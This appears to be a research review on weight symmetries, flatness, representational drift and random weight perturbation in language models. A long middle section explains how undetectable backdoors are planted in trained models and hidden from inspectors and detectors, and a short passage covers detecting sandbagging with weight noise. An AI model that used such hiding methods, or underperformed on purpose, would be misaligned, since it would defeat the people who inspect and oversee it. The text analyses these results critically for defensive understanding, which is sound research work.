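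The language model Phi-2 does not meet the invertibility assumption, so Evans and Tanner replaced the later layers with a linear approximation. From this they estimated that they could reduce the rank of the weights from 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on their validation samples. The Lipschitz bound gave a more cautious rank of 2,100. Evans and Tanner treat the linear estimate as a way to find sensitive layers rather than as a formal certificate.

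### One function with different tolerances

A network with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 computes 6x, and so does one with w₁ = 20 and w₂ = 0.3. Adding 0.1 to every weight changes their outputs to 6.51x and 8.04x, respectively. The table compares them with a third version, in which both weights equal √6, or about 2.449.

| Weights | Output | After adding 0.1 to each weight | After raising each weight by 1% | Trace of the Hessian |
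|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 6x | 6.51x | 6.12x | 13 |
| 2.449 and 2.449 | 6x | 6.50x | 6.12x | 12 |
| 20 and 0.3 | 6x | 8.04x | 6.12x | 400.09 |

The settings (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both give the output 6x and are about 18 apart. The output changes along the straight line between them, and at the midpoint, where the weights are 11 and 1.65, it is 18.15x. The output stays at 6x along a curved path, where each step multiplies the first weight by 1.01 and divides the second by 1.01. About 231 such steps lead from the first setting to the second. A tester who compared outputs after every step would find no difference, but by the end, small random noise of a given size in the weights would raise the loss about 31 times as much as at the start.

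The same freedom can make a network more tolerant of noise. Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic balancing*, studied recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, and gave each neuron its own scaling factor. They proved that sensitivity to small noise in the neurons' activity is a convex function of the logarithms of these factors, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Their method adjusts each connection using information available at its two ends, until every neuron's incoming and outgoing connections are in balance. The network's response to every noise-free input stays exactly the same throughout. The balanced setting is also the most tolerant in the small example, where the noise is in the weights.

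### The dispute over flatness

Researchers have long linked the curvature of the loss to generalization, or how well a network does on new inputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks generalize better when training ends in a wide, flat region of the loss. In 2017, Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches of examples tended to end in sharper regions than training with small batches.

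Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that scaling can make the same function look as sharp as one likes. If one layer's weights are multiplied by α and the next layer's are divided by α, the curvature falls by a factor of α² in the first layer and rises by the same factor in the next. Any minimum of a ReLU network where the curvature is not zero therefore has an equivalent whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once. Defining flatness as the volume of the surrounding low-loss region does not help, because scaling extends that region without limit. The region around every such minimum then has infinite volume, so all of these minima count as equally flat.

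The objection is sound for generalization. The weights (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) give the same output on every new input, so their difference in curvature is no reason to expect one to generalize better. But they still differ in how much change they tolerate, as adding 0.1 to each weight shows. Dinh and colleagues also could not construct the same problem for one of the measures in use, which is based on the worst change within a randomly chosen subspace of the weights.

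One kind of reply is to measure edits in proportion to the weights. *ASAM* (2021) defines an adaptive sharpness that scaling does not affect. In the table, raising every weight by 1% has the same effect on all three networks. Adaptive sharpness is the better guide for a verifier when the edits come from floating-point rounding, because rounding errors are roughly proportional to each weight. Ordinary curvature is appropriate for noise of one fixed size.

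In 2021, Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness, which multiplies curvature by the scale of the weights. In the small network, multiplying the curvature for w₁ by the square of w₁ gives 36 both for the weights 2 and 3 (9 × 4) and for the weights 20 and 0.3 (0.09 × 400). *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) replaces ordinary distance between weights with the Fisher information metric, which measures how far a change in the weights moves the output probabilities, so a path along which those probabilities stay exactly the same has zero length.

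Researchers still dispute whether these corrected measures predict generalization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) says they restored the link between flatness and generalization. But *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) studied image networks trained from scratch and fine-tuned image and language models, and found that adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. Adaptive sharpness instead correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which could go with better or worse generalization depending on the setup. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023), which relates flatness to how strongly outputs respond to changes in representations, found no significant correlation for relative flatness.

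The strongest evidence for relative flatness came from experiments on grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data long before it does well on new inputs. According to *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), these earlier experiments found that relative flatness consistently predicted generalization, and that pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed generalization considerably.

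Opazo shows that those experiments trained against an upper bound on relative flatness, which depends on the squared size of the last layer's weights. In a network with two classes and one feature, the last-layer weights (−1, 1) and (0, 2) give the same probabilities and the same relative flatness, but their sums of squares are 2 and 4, so the bound doubles. In 45 paired tests of a single training step, penalizing the bound changed equivalent networks in different ways, and the difference disappeared once Opazo subtracted the average row from the last layer. Longer runs on image data showed a large, reversible loss of generalization, but less consistent evidence of a delay specifically after memorization. The grokking result is therefore weaker evidence that flatness itself causes generalization than it first appeared.

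### How a representation can drift while the output stays fixed

In the small example, a neutral path changes a single hidden activation. Larger networks allow many more neutral changes, and Braun and colleagues give a formula for all of them in two-layer linear networks with the lowest possible squared error on their training data. The formula holds for any data, provided the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as the input or output layer, whichever is smaller.

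The formula divides the work of W₁ according to the input directions it acts on:

- Directions that the task needs pass into the hidden layer through a matrix Q, which can be almost anything as long as it loses no information about them.
- Directions that vary in the data but are irrelevant to the task can also enter the hidden layer, provided W₂ is able to cancel their effect on the output.
- Directions that never occur in the data can have any weights at all.

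W₂ then reverses Q, cancels the interference and can act in any way on hidden directions that the data never occupy. The weights that satisfy these conditions form the *solution manifold*, a continuous surface on which every point gives the same outputs for the training data.

In the simulations where Braun and colleagues saw a fixed decoder fail, the weights took a random walk along this surface. When a step changes the activations from h to Qh, the network's second layer changes from W₂ to W₂Q⁻¹, so the output stays the same. The decoder fails because it keeps its old weights a, and so computes a·Qh instead of a·h. Neuroscientists have seen recorded brain activity drift in animals whose behaviour is stable, and the simulations show that such drift need not mean the underlying function has changed.

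### Which kinds of noise limit the drift

A requirement to tolerate noisy inputs does not prevent this drift. If each entry of the input receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected loss is

½σ² ‖W₂W₁‖² + constant

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Only the product W₂W₁ matters, so every way of dividing it between the two layers does equally well. Input noise does penalize large weights on unused directions. In the example where x₁ always equals x₂, the sum of squares is 18 for the weights 3 and 3, and 20,018 for the weights 103 and −97. Testing on a second data set does not determine the representation either. Braun and colleagues prove that networks with the lowest possible error on both sets can still have almost arbitrary representations.

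Noise in the weights is different. With the noise in each layer scaled to simplify the result, the expected loss over P training examples is

(1/2P) (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant)

where X holds all the inputs and W₁X the hidden activations. The two layers now appear separately, so the division of work between them matters. The networks that tolerate weight noise best are those with the smallest combined total for hidden activations and output weights. Braun and colleagues prove that these all have the same representational similarity matrix, which the training data determine completely.

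With one weight in each layer, two networks compute 6x with the greatest tolerance of weight noise. Both weights are √6 in one network and −√6 in the other. The product of the hidden activations for any two inputs is the same in both networks, but the activations have opposite signs, so a probe that worked on one network would fail on the other. In larger networks, the activations can also rotate. Tolerance of weight noise therefore determines how the activations for different inputs relate to one another, but a probe with fixed weights can still fail.

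The proof also applies only to networks with the smallest possible expected rise in loss under weight noise. At the setting (2, 3), the expected rise is only 8% above this minimum, but the hidden activation is 18% smaller than in the balanced network, and the entries of the similarity matrix are a third smaller.

### Nonlinear networks and large models

These formulas depend on the network being linear. A full description of the solution manifold is intractable even for two-layer nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues instead edited their ReLU networks trained on MNIST in ways that left the output exactly the same. These edits could produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task. The networks also lost tolerance to image noise and weight noise in the same pattern as in the linear theory. Duplicating neurons reduced tolerance to weight noise less than rescaling them or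 adding idle ones did, because noise in the copies partly averages out.

The simulations show that nonlinear networks can also change their weights without changing their output, and that doing so can similarly make them less tolerant of weight noise. They do not prove that a ReLU network with the best possible tolerance of weight noise must have one particular similarity matrix. The researchers tried only a few families of edits, and other equivalent networks may exist that those edits cannot reach.

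In a large language model, the exact symmetries hold wherever the layers have the required form, and the curvature formula holds when the noise is small enough that higher-order terms do not matter. There is no general proof of the link between tolerance of weight noise and representation, and the theorem does not cover large models because they are nonlinear and may not be at the lowest possible training loss. So if an edited language model tolerates weight noise as well as before, an operator cannot conclude from this that its activations still carry the same meaning.

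## Theory: hidden changes that no efficient inspection can find

Symmetries and flat directions explain how a network can change without affecting its test results. An inspector who has the weights can also look for odd patterns in them or search for inputs that produce strange answers. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, someone can plant a change that defeats every inspection of this kind, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard for computers as most experts believe.

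### Computational indistinguishability

The proofs use a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin and gives an inspector either a model from an honest training procedure or one with a hidden change. The inspector examines the model and answers "honest" or "altered". The inspector's *advantage* is

|P("altered" when the model is altered) − P("altered" when it is honest)|

An inspector's advantage is 0 if they guess and 1 if they are always right. An inspector is efficient if the time they need grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the problem. The two kinds of model are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient inspector's advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

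An inspector with unlimited time might still find a hidden change. If the change depends on a secret 128-bit key, trying every key would expose it, but this would take about 10 billion billion years at a trillion keys a second.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to trained models. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change minor details of any application so that the model approves it. This backdoor is undetectable if the firm's models are computationally indistinguishable from models trained by the procedure the bank asked for. It is *black-box undetectable* if this holds for inspectors who can only query the model, and *white-box undetectable* if it holds even for inspectors who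 have the architecture and every weight.

Under either definition, the altered models must be almost exactly as accurate as honestly trained ones. Measuring accuracy is an efficient inspection, so a consistent difference in accuracy would help the inspector tell them apart.

### The 2022 theorems

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which follows if there are *one-way functions*, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If the assumption holds, anyone who trains a model can give it a black-box undetectable backdoor. Without the key, no efficient search, however well it chooses its tests, can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

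This backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing many altered inputs does not make someone better able to produce a new one. But the theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from an inspector who reads the weights, who may be able to tell that the model contains a backdoor but still be unable to find an input that triggers it.

The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The hidden weights come from a random number generator, the nonlinear step is a cosine, and training sets only the output weights. The theorem assumes that at least one of two problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently. Cryptographers rely on similar problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum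 computers. The theorem also assumes that the model's outputs do not fall too close to the boundary between its two answers.

Under these assumptions, an inspector who has all the weights and the training data still cannot efficiently tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The dishonest trainer changes only the source of the random numbers, so a proof that the firm ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. Unlike the black-box version, this backdoor is easy to copy once someone has seen it used. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, under a different assumption about detecting hidden patterns in random data.

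The white-box theorem holds for any efficient method of training the output weights, including methods designed to resist small malicious changes to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that such backdoors are an obstacle to certifying robustness. If such backdoors exist for a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, no efficient inspection can distinguish those classifiers from ones where every input has a close neighbour that gets a different answer.

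### Extensions to trained deep networks

Most networks in use have many trained layers, so the 2022 white-box results do not cover them. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, proved a theorem that covers any training procedure, provided that the developer then applies *indistinguishability obfuscation* to the network. This technique rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. Assuming that such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor exists for every network produced this way. The paper also extends the approach to language models, by further assuming a method for hiding messages in ordinary text.

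The theorem does not apply to an ordinary weight file, because the inspector compares an obfuscated altered network with an obfuscated honest one. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) avoid indistinguishability obfuscation, which they consider still impractical. Their theorem applies to existing image classifiers that end in one or more fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. These classifiers include common convolutional networks and Vision Transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches). Inserting the backdoor changes only the fully connected layers.

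### Neutral noise as cover

The 2022 white-box proofs compare altered models with honest ones whose hidden weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of a pre-trained network have no such known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding independent Gaussian noise to some of the weights in the last layers. Each draw of noise gives a slightly different copy of the original network. The altered model has the same kind of noise, plus a patterned change along a secret direction. The inspector has to distinguish the altered model from a random noisy copy.

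For this comparison to be meaningful, the noisy copies must be harmless. The proof therefore limits the noise so that no logit moves by as much as half the margin. The rest of the proof shows that recognizing the altered model is at least as hard as the detection problem in *sparse principal component analysis*, or sparse PCA. In that problem, someone receives t lists of d random numbers. Either the numbers are all independent with variance 1, or the lists vary more along one hidden direction, where the variance is 1 + θ. The direction involves only k of the d positions. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell which is the case when θ is small compared with

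k √(ln d / t)

In the network, each list represents the incoming weights of one altered neuron, and θ is the variance of the patterned change divided by the variance of the noise in each weight. Evidence for the assumption comes from a long-standing conjecture about finding a small, fully connected group of points hidden in a large random graph.

Noise that does not affect the model's answers therefore hides the change. Without it, θ would be infinite and the theorem would not apply. Doubling the noise's standard deviation divides θ by four, which makes the pattern harder to find. But too much noise would change the answers, and the copies would no longer count as clean. A network with wider margins tolerates more noise, which makes a planted change easier to hide.

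The paper describes the noisy copies as computing the same function as the original on every input, but its proof covers only inputs with a large enough margin. In the experiments, the copies agreed with the original on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images, so they are neutral but not functionally equivalent. The lowest figure came from a small convolutional network, where noise changed 2.8% of the answers but lowered accuracy by only 0.24 percentage points. The argument that noise cannot create a backdoor also has a gap, because it requires wide margins on inputs that contain a trigger, while the stated assumption covers only ordinary inputs. The researchers did test their own triggers, which worked about as often on the noisy copies as on the originals.

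Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, raise a different objection. The proof compares the altered model with noisy copies instead of the original, and training does not naturally produce such copies. Choudhary and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter, because a detector that flags the altered model must also flag harmless noisy copies about as often. That is a good reply if the detector has to identify backdoors specifically, but a platform that distributes models could simply reject any file whose weights look as if someone has added noise. The theorem does not exclude this cruder rule, which would reject few honest publishers' files if they rarely release noisy ones.

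### What the experiments found

Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on the image datasets CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Network and images | Original | Noise only | Noise and planted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% |
| Small convolutional network, SVHN | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% |
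| Small convolutional network, GTSRB | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Vision Transformer, SVHN | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Vision Transformer, GTSRB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The altered networks gave the planted response on 61% to 99.6% of images with the trigger, depending on the network and the data. Three published detectors had little success in finding it. Each examined ten altered models and ten noisy copies in each of the nine settings, and their average advantage was 0.12.

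Choudhary and colleagues treat an advantage of 0 as the baseline for guessing, but they take the absolute value of each difference, so chance errors do not cancel. With ten models of each kind, deciding by fair coin toss would give an average advantage of about 0.18. One detector, UNICORN, reached 0.50 in two settings, but with so few models this is weak evidence that it can find the change. The results show that these three detectors are unreliable here, but only the theorem addresses whether every efficient detector would fail.

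The paper's abstract gives the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8 points, but the full results range from 0.2 to 9.1. A test of 10,000 images could easily fail to detect a drop of 0.2 points, such as the Vision Transformer's on CIFAR-10. A tester who knows the original's accuracy would notice the 8.5-point drop in the altered ResNet-18, but someone who downloads the model without that information may take it for a mediocre classifier.

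The larger drops also raise a problem for the claim of undetectability, because the noisy copies lose almost no accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across runs was 0.6 percentage points for the noisy copies and 4.3 for the altered models. If these spreads are roughly normal, flagging every model with accuracy below 85% would catch about 94% of the altered models and fewer than 1% of the noisy copies, an advantage of over 0.9.

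This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers become very wide. But the planted changes in the experiments were very large by the theorem's measure. In ResNet-18's last layer, d is 512, k is 22 and the change affected the weights of ten neurons, so θ should be small compared with 0.79 times k. It was between 419 and 1,164 times k. Choudhary and colleagues argue that these values are compatible with the theorem because θ did not grow faster than k from one architecture to another. Yet with ten altered neurons and θ at 419 times k, the threshold would reach θ only when the natural logarithm of the layer's width was about 1.8 million.

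At the tested settings, an inspector with the original weights could probably also tell the planted change from harmless noise. In ResNet-18, the noise adds about 512 times its variance to the squared distance each neuron's weights move. The planted change adds at least 9,200 times that variance on average, so it would move the weights much further. The theorem may well apply to sufficiently wide networks, but these experiments do not show that it protects a working backdoor from detection at the sizes tested.

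### Hiding a change in directions the network already uses

A trained classifier must already have directions in its activations that separate one class from another. Eggen and colleagues strengthen one of these directions instead of adding noise. They argue that an inspector could not tell the result from a pattern the network had learned in training. They conjecture, but do not prove, that detection is infeasible in practice. The conjecture applies only to an inspector who has no clean version of the model and cannot train one, and it doesn't specify how strong the change can be before it becomes detectable.

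The experiments used ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on four sets of images. After the edit, the trigger made the networks label between 85% and 100% of images from the chosen class as the intended wrong class. But the same trigger often worked on the unedited network too. It made the Vision Transformer label cars as trucks 91% of the time before the edit and 95% afterwards, so the edit contributed little. In another case, the edit raised the rate from near zero to 89%.

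After the edit, the accuracy of Eggen and colleagues' Vision Transformers usually stayed within one percentage point of the original, but ResNet-18's fell from 93% to 84% in one case and from 94% to 89% in another. They describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, which is true of most of the Vision Transformer results but not of these two ResNet-18 results. Like the noise-based method, the edit therefore leaves accuracy nearly unchanged for some networks but not for others.

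### How far the theorems reach

The undetectability results concern an inspector who has no trusted original for comparison. Anyone who has the original file can see that the altered one is different, but not necessarily whether the difference is harmless. The sparse PCA proof holds even if the inspector knows the original weights. Subtracting them leaves either noise alone or noise with a pattern in it, and the proof assumes that telling these apart is infeasible.

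All the theorems also depend on unproven assumptions. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that the lattice problems are hard, although cryptographers have studied both for decades. The sparse PCA guarantee is weaker than the others even if its assumption is true. Under it, an efficient inspector's advantage tends to zero as the layers grow, but with no bound on how slowly. An advantage of 1/ln d, where d is the layer width, would satisfy the guarantee, and that is still 0.16 at a width of 512. Sparse PCA also has known algorithms that are faster than exhaustive search, which prevents a guarantee as strong as the one for digital signatures.

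The theorems prove that undetectable changes can exist, but don't estimate how many released models contain one. They also concern changes that someone deliberately hides. Rounding a model's weights or fine-tuning it may have side effects that tests miss, but there is no reason to expect them to be as hard to find as a cryptographic secret.

### Neutralizing a change without finding it

A model's owner may be able to stop a backdoor from working without detecting it. Choudhary and colleagues recommend this approach, citing 2025 theoretical work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan. The 2022 paper already contained one such result, for models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. Its method adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs. If two inputs are much closer together than the typical size of the noise, their averages must be nearly equal,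 however the trainer designed the model.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, moving an input by 0.1σ can change the exact average by at most 0.08 out of a possible 2, so a backdoor that relies on such a small alteration has almost no effect. Moving the input by 4σ can change the average by up to 1.91, so averaging no longer protects against the backdoor. The owner therefore needs to know roughly how large an alteration the backdoor uses, and a trainer who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses a larger one. Increasing σ gives more protection but makes the averaged model less accurate, and the proof that it remains accurate requires the true relationship between inputs and outputs to be smooth.

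Further training is another option, but it can fail completely. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has a counterpart that gives the same output on every input but that gradient descent cannot change. The counterpart is similar in size, with one more layer. A small change to any one of its weights leaves every output the same, so the gradient of the loss is zero for any loss function and any training data.

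An owner would probably notice a model that didn't respond to training at all. The black-box backdoor can survive training less conspicuously. Without the key, nobody can produce a training example that activates it, so in many designs gradient descent has no effect on the weights involved while the rest of the network trains normally. The theorem on frozen networks applies only to gradient descent. A network unaffected by a change to any one weight may still respond to changes in several at once, so random noise might disrupt a backdoor that further training does not affect. In 2022, it was still an open question whether the white-box backdoors for random features can survive gradient descent.

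In experiments from 2026, Eggen and colleagues tried removing weights, limiting their size and adding noise to them, stopping each treatment before accuracy fell by more than 5%. They report that no defence neutralized the backdoor without making the model unusable. In one ResNet-18 test, though, limiting the size of the weights reduced the trigger's success rate from 88% to 35%, not far above the 27% measured on the unedited network.

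Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of their altered models on a few hundred clean images. After 20 passes through these images, the trigger's success rate fell from 80% to 3% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, and from 75% to 5% for the small convolutional network on traffic signs. For the same small network on CIFAR-10, a single pass raised accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%. The trigger still worked more than 99% of the time after all 20 passes, so an owner might have mistaken the higher accuracy for a repair.

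## Experiments that change weights at random

The curvature formula covers only small noise in the weights, and it doesn't show how much noise a working language model can tolerate. Researchers have tested this directly by randomly changing the weights of trained models and running the models again.

### Which kinds of noise do the most harm

Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, first reduced each weight matrix in several models to a few dozen distinct values, each shared by many weights. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, this raised perplexity on a standard text from 8.64 to 9.08 (lower is better). They then replaced the shared values but kept the same groups of weights. This moves all the weights in a group together, unlike adding independent noise to each weight.

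The table shows the effect of changing a single matrix in layer 10 of this model and of SmolLM2, which has 135 million weights.

| Change to the matrix | Variance of the Llama weights, relative to the original | Perplexity, Llama | Perplexity, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.08 | 27.52 |
| Halve every value | 0.25 | 9.18 | 28.25 |
| Double every value | 4 | 9.59 | 30.58 |
| New random values, in the original order of size | 0.3 | 9.17 | 28.35 |
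| New random values, in random order | 1.2 | 9.76 | 43.92 |
| Shuffle the positions of all the weights | 1 | 9.82 | 43.02 |
| Take the square root of each value, keeping its sign | 55 | 1,160 | 31.51 |
| The same, rescaled to the original mean and variance | 1 | 9.09 | 27.8 |

In Llama, a large change in the variance of the weights did by far the most damage. Taking the square roots of the weights multiplied their variance by 55 and raised perplexity to 1,160, but rescaling the same values to the original mean and variance brought perplexity back to 9.09. SmolLM2 has larger weights, so the same operation raised their variance only about fourfold and perplexity by about 14%.

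Aizpurua and colleagues give equal importance to the order of the values, meaning which weights are larger than which. But losing the order while roughly keeping the variance did about as much harm as shuffling the whole matrix. Either change raised perplexity by 7% or 8% in the larger model and by 56% to 60% in the smaller one. Measured by perplexity, completely scrambling one of the middle matrices did little harm to the larger model, which has 8 billion weights.

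Other layers tolerate much less. With new random values in random order, Llama's perplexity was 2,260 for layer 1, 9.76 for layer 10 and 47.30 for layer 30, near the end of the network. Keeping the original order reduced these figures to 11.30, 9.17 and 10.00.

The paper states that losing the order was worse at every depth, but its results include an exception. In layer 1 of Llama, an edit that broke the order but kept each value's sign gave a perplexity of 9.64, while one that kept the order but added a constant to every value gave 117.39. The likely reason is that these models normalize their activations with RMSNorm, which divides each list of activations by its typical size. This largely cancels a uniform change of scale, but RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average, so the effect of an added constant carries over into later layers.

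The paper's individual figures are also rough. Two of its tables give different perplexities, 20.98 and 13.22, for what appears to be the same edit to a third model, a compressed Llama with 3 billion weights.

The difference between the two types of noise is clearest when many layers change at once. Aizpurua and colleagues started at the end of the network and replaced the weights of one block of layers after another with random values in the same rank order. After only two blocks, perplexity was more than 100,000 times its starting value in all three models. When they also rescaled the new values each time to preserve the mean and variance of the weights, the 8-billion-weight model stayed within 1.6 times its starting perplexity until more than half of the network had new values. The compressed Llama stayed within twice its starting value until about half of its blocks had new values. SmolLM2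 reached five times its starting value after a third of its blocks and collapsed after two thirds.

Larger models therefore seem to tolerate more, although these three differ in more than size, and perplexity can hide many changed predictions.

### Earlier uses of random changes

Random weight changes have long been used to train networks. In 2001, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio showed that guessing all the weights at random could solve some benchmark problems of the time, and concluded that those benchmarks were too easy. Evolution strategies, which Salimans and colleagues revived for large networks in 2017, add noise to the weights and move them towards the noisy copies that score best. Most random changes to a deep network damage it, so in 2018 Lehman and colleagues proposed "safe mutations", which make smaller changes to the weights that the output is most sensitive to, so that more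 of the changes are close to neutral.

### How often noise leaves a score intact

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, March 2026) reported that large language models can often keep their accuracy when noise is added to every weight at once. The experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight. A typical weight in the Llama matrix from the table is about 0.014, so noise of this size would change it by about a third but raise the variance of the matrix by only about an eighth.

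Gan and Isola define *solution density* as the probability that a random edit improves the score by at least m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the list of weights, ε is the noise and s is the score on some task. With m = 0, this is the share of noisy copies that do at least as well as the original, which is a strict form of mutational robustness.

They made 500 noisy copies of each model. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The largest model has about 64 times as many weights as the smallest, so noise of the same standard deviation moves its weights about eight times as far in total, yet it tolerated the noise much better.

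If noise changed which questions a model answered correctly but not its underlying ability, about half of the copies would match or beat the original on any given test. A share of 64% therefore does not mean that most of these copies are better at mathematics. The rise from 0% to around 60% could mostly be because larger models are harder to damage.

The evidence for real improvement comes from larger values of m. Gan and Isola found that the share of copies with a gain of at least 5% also grew with model size. Chance would rarely produce a gain that large on the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions. If noise changed the result on 10% of the questions, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change would typically be about 0.9 percentage points.

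Some of the improvement comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final answer after four hash signs, and a strict marking program rejects correct answers in any other format. Gan and Isola examined the combined answers of 50 selected copies of the 3-billion-weight model. Compared with the original model's results, 19.0% of the questions became correct because the format was now right, and 12.3% because the answer itself was now right.

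They also investigated what makes such copies common, using a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. They made 1,000 random edits to each of three versions of the network and tested them on a straight line. In the untrained version, small edits barely changed the predictions. The version trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so no edit could help. In the version trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other curves, different edits produced different plausible continuations, and some fitted the line better than the unedited network did. This suggests that varied training data matter, but it does not show that large language models work the same way.

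### When one score says little about another

Gan and Isola next tested whether the same edits help on every task. They scored 500 noisy copies on seven tasks: four in mathematics, and one each in programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. They ranked the copies on each task and calculated the *spectral discordance*:

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings for each pair of tasks)

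D is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. With seven tasks, it cannot exceed about 1.17. D rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists that gain on some tasks and lose on others.

Unrelated rankings are not enough to support that conclusion. A value of D near 1 means that a copy's rank on one task is a poor predictor of its rank on another, not that a gain on one brings a loss on the other. A low rank isn't necessarily a loss. When 64% of copies match or beat the original on GSM8K, a copy that does better than only 40% of the others is still at least as good as the original. Chance variation in the scores also weakens the correlations, which pushes D towards 1 even if the copies' true abilities rise and fall together.

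Even unrelated rankings make an edited model harder to test, because a steady GSM8K score is little evidence that the model has also kept its score in chemistry. An edited copy in the top tenth on GSM8K would still have about a 50% chance of being in the bottom half in chemistry.

A higher score after adding noise to a model's weights is weak evidence of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability. Tice and colleagues argued in 2025 that such noise can reveal sandbagging by restoring the hidden performance. But Gan and Isola's method also raised the scores of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have published its training data and methods, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform.

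### The dispute over neural thickets

Gan and Isola turned their finding into a simple training method, RandOpt. It creates up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on 200 practice questions, keeps the best 50 and answers new questions by combining their outputs in a vote. RandOpt raised Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. They argue that it works because the weights of a large trained model are surrounded by a "thicket" of other weight settings that are expert at different tasks.

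In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues confirmed the gains but disputed the explanation. When they ran the original code on OLMo 3 7B Instruct, scores improved on all seven tasks, by 0.7 to 25.2 percentage points. They then tested how much of the noise was necessary.

On Countdown, adding noise to all the weights raised the model's score from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to any single block of layers produced much of this gain. Within the first block, adding noise to a single component was enough to produce at least 85% of the gain.

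They next added noise to the logits instead of the weights. Each "copy" was the same model with its own fixed list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. They added this list to the logits at every step and for every question, so one copy might slightly favour the word "so" throughout, while another favoured "but". The selection and voting worked as before. The table gives the results on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems.

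| Method, with OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model, one answer | 63.3% |
| Noise in all weights, best 50 of 1,000 copies | 74.7% |
| Noise in all weights, best 50 of 5,000 copies | 80.7% |
| Noise in the logits only, best 50 of 1,000 copies | 81.3% |
| Unmodified model, vote over 50 sampled answers | 77.7% |

The weight method's score rises from 74.7% to 80.7% when it has 5,000 copies to choose from. That is only two answers short of the logit method's 81.3% on the 300-question test. In a separate comparison under the original conditions, with 5,000 copies for each method, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method was significantly better in three of the other six.

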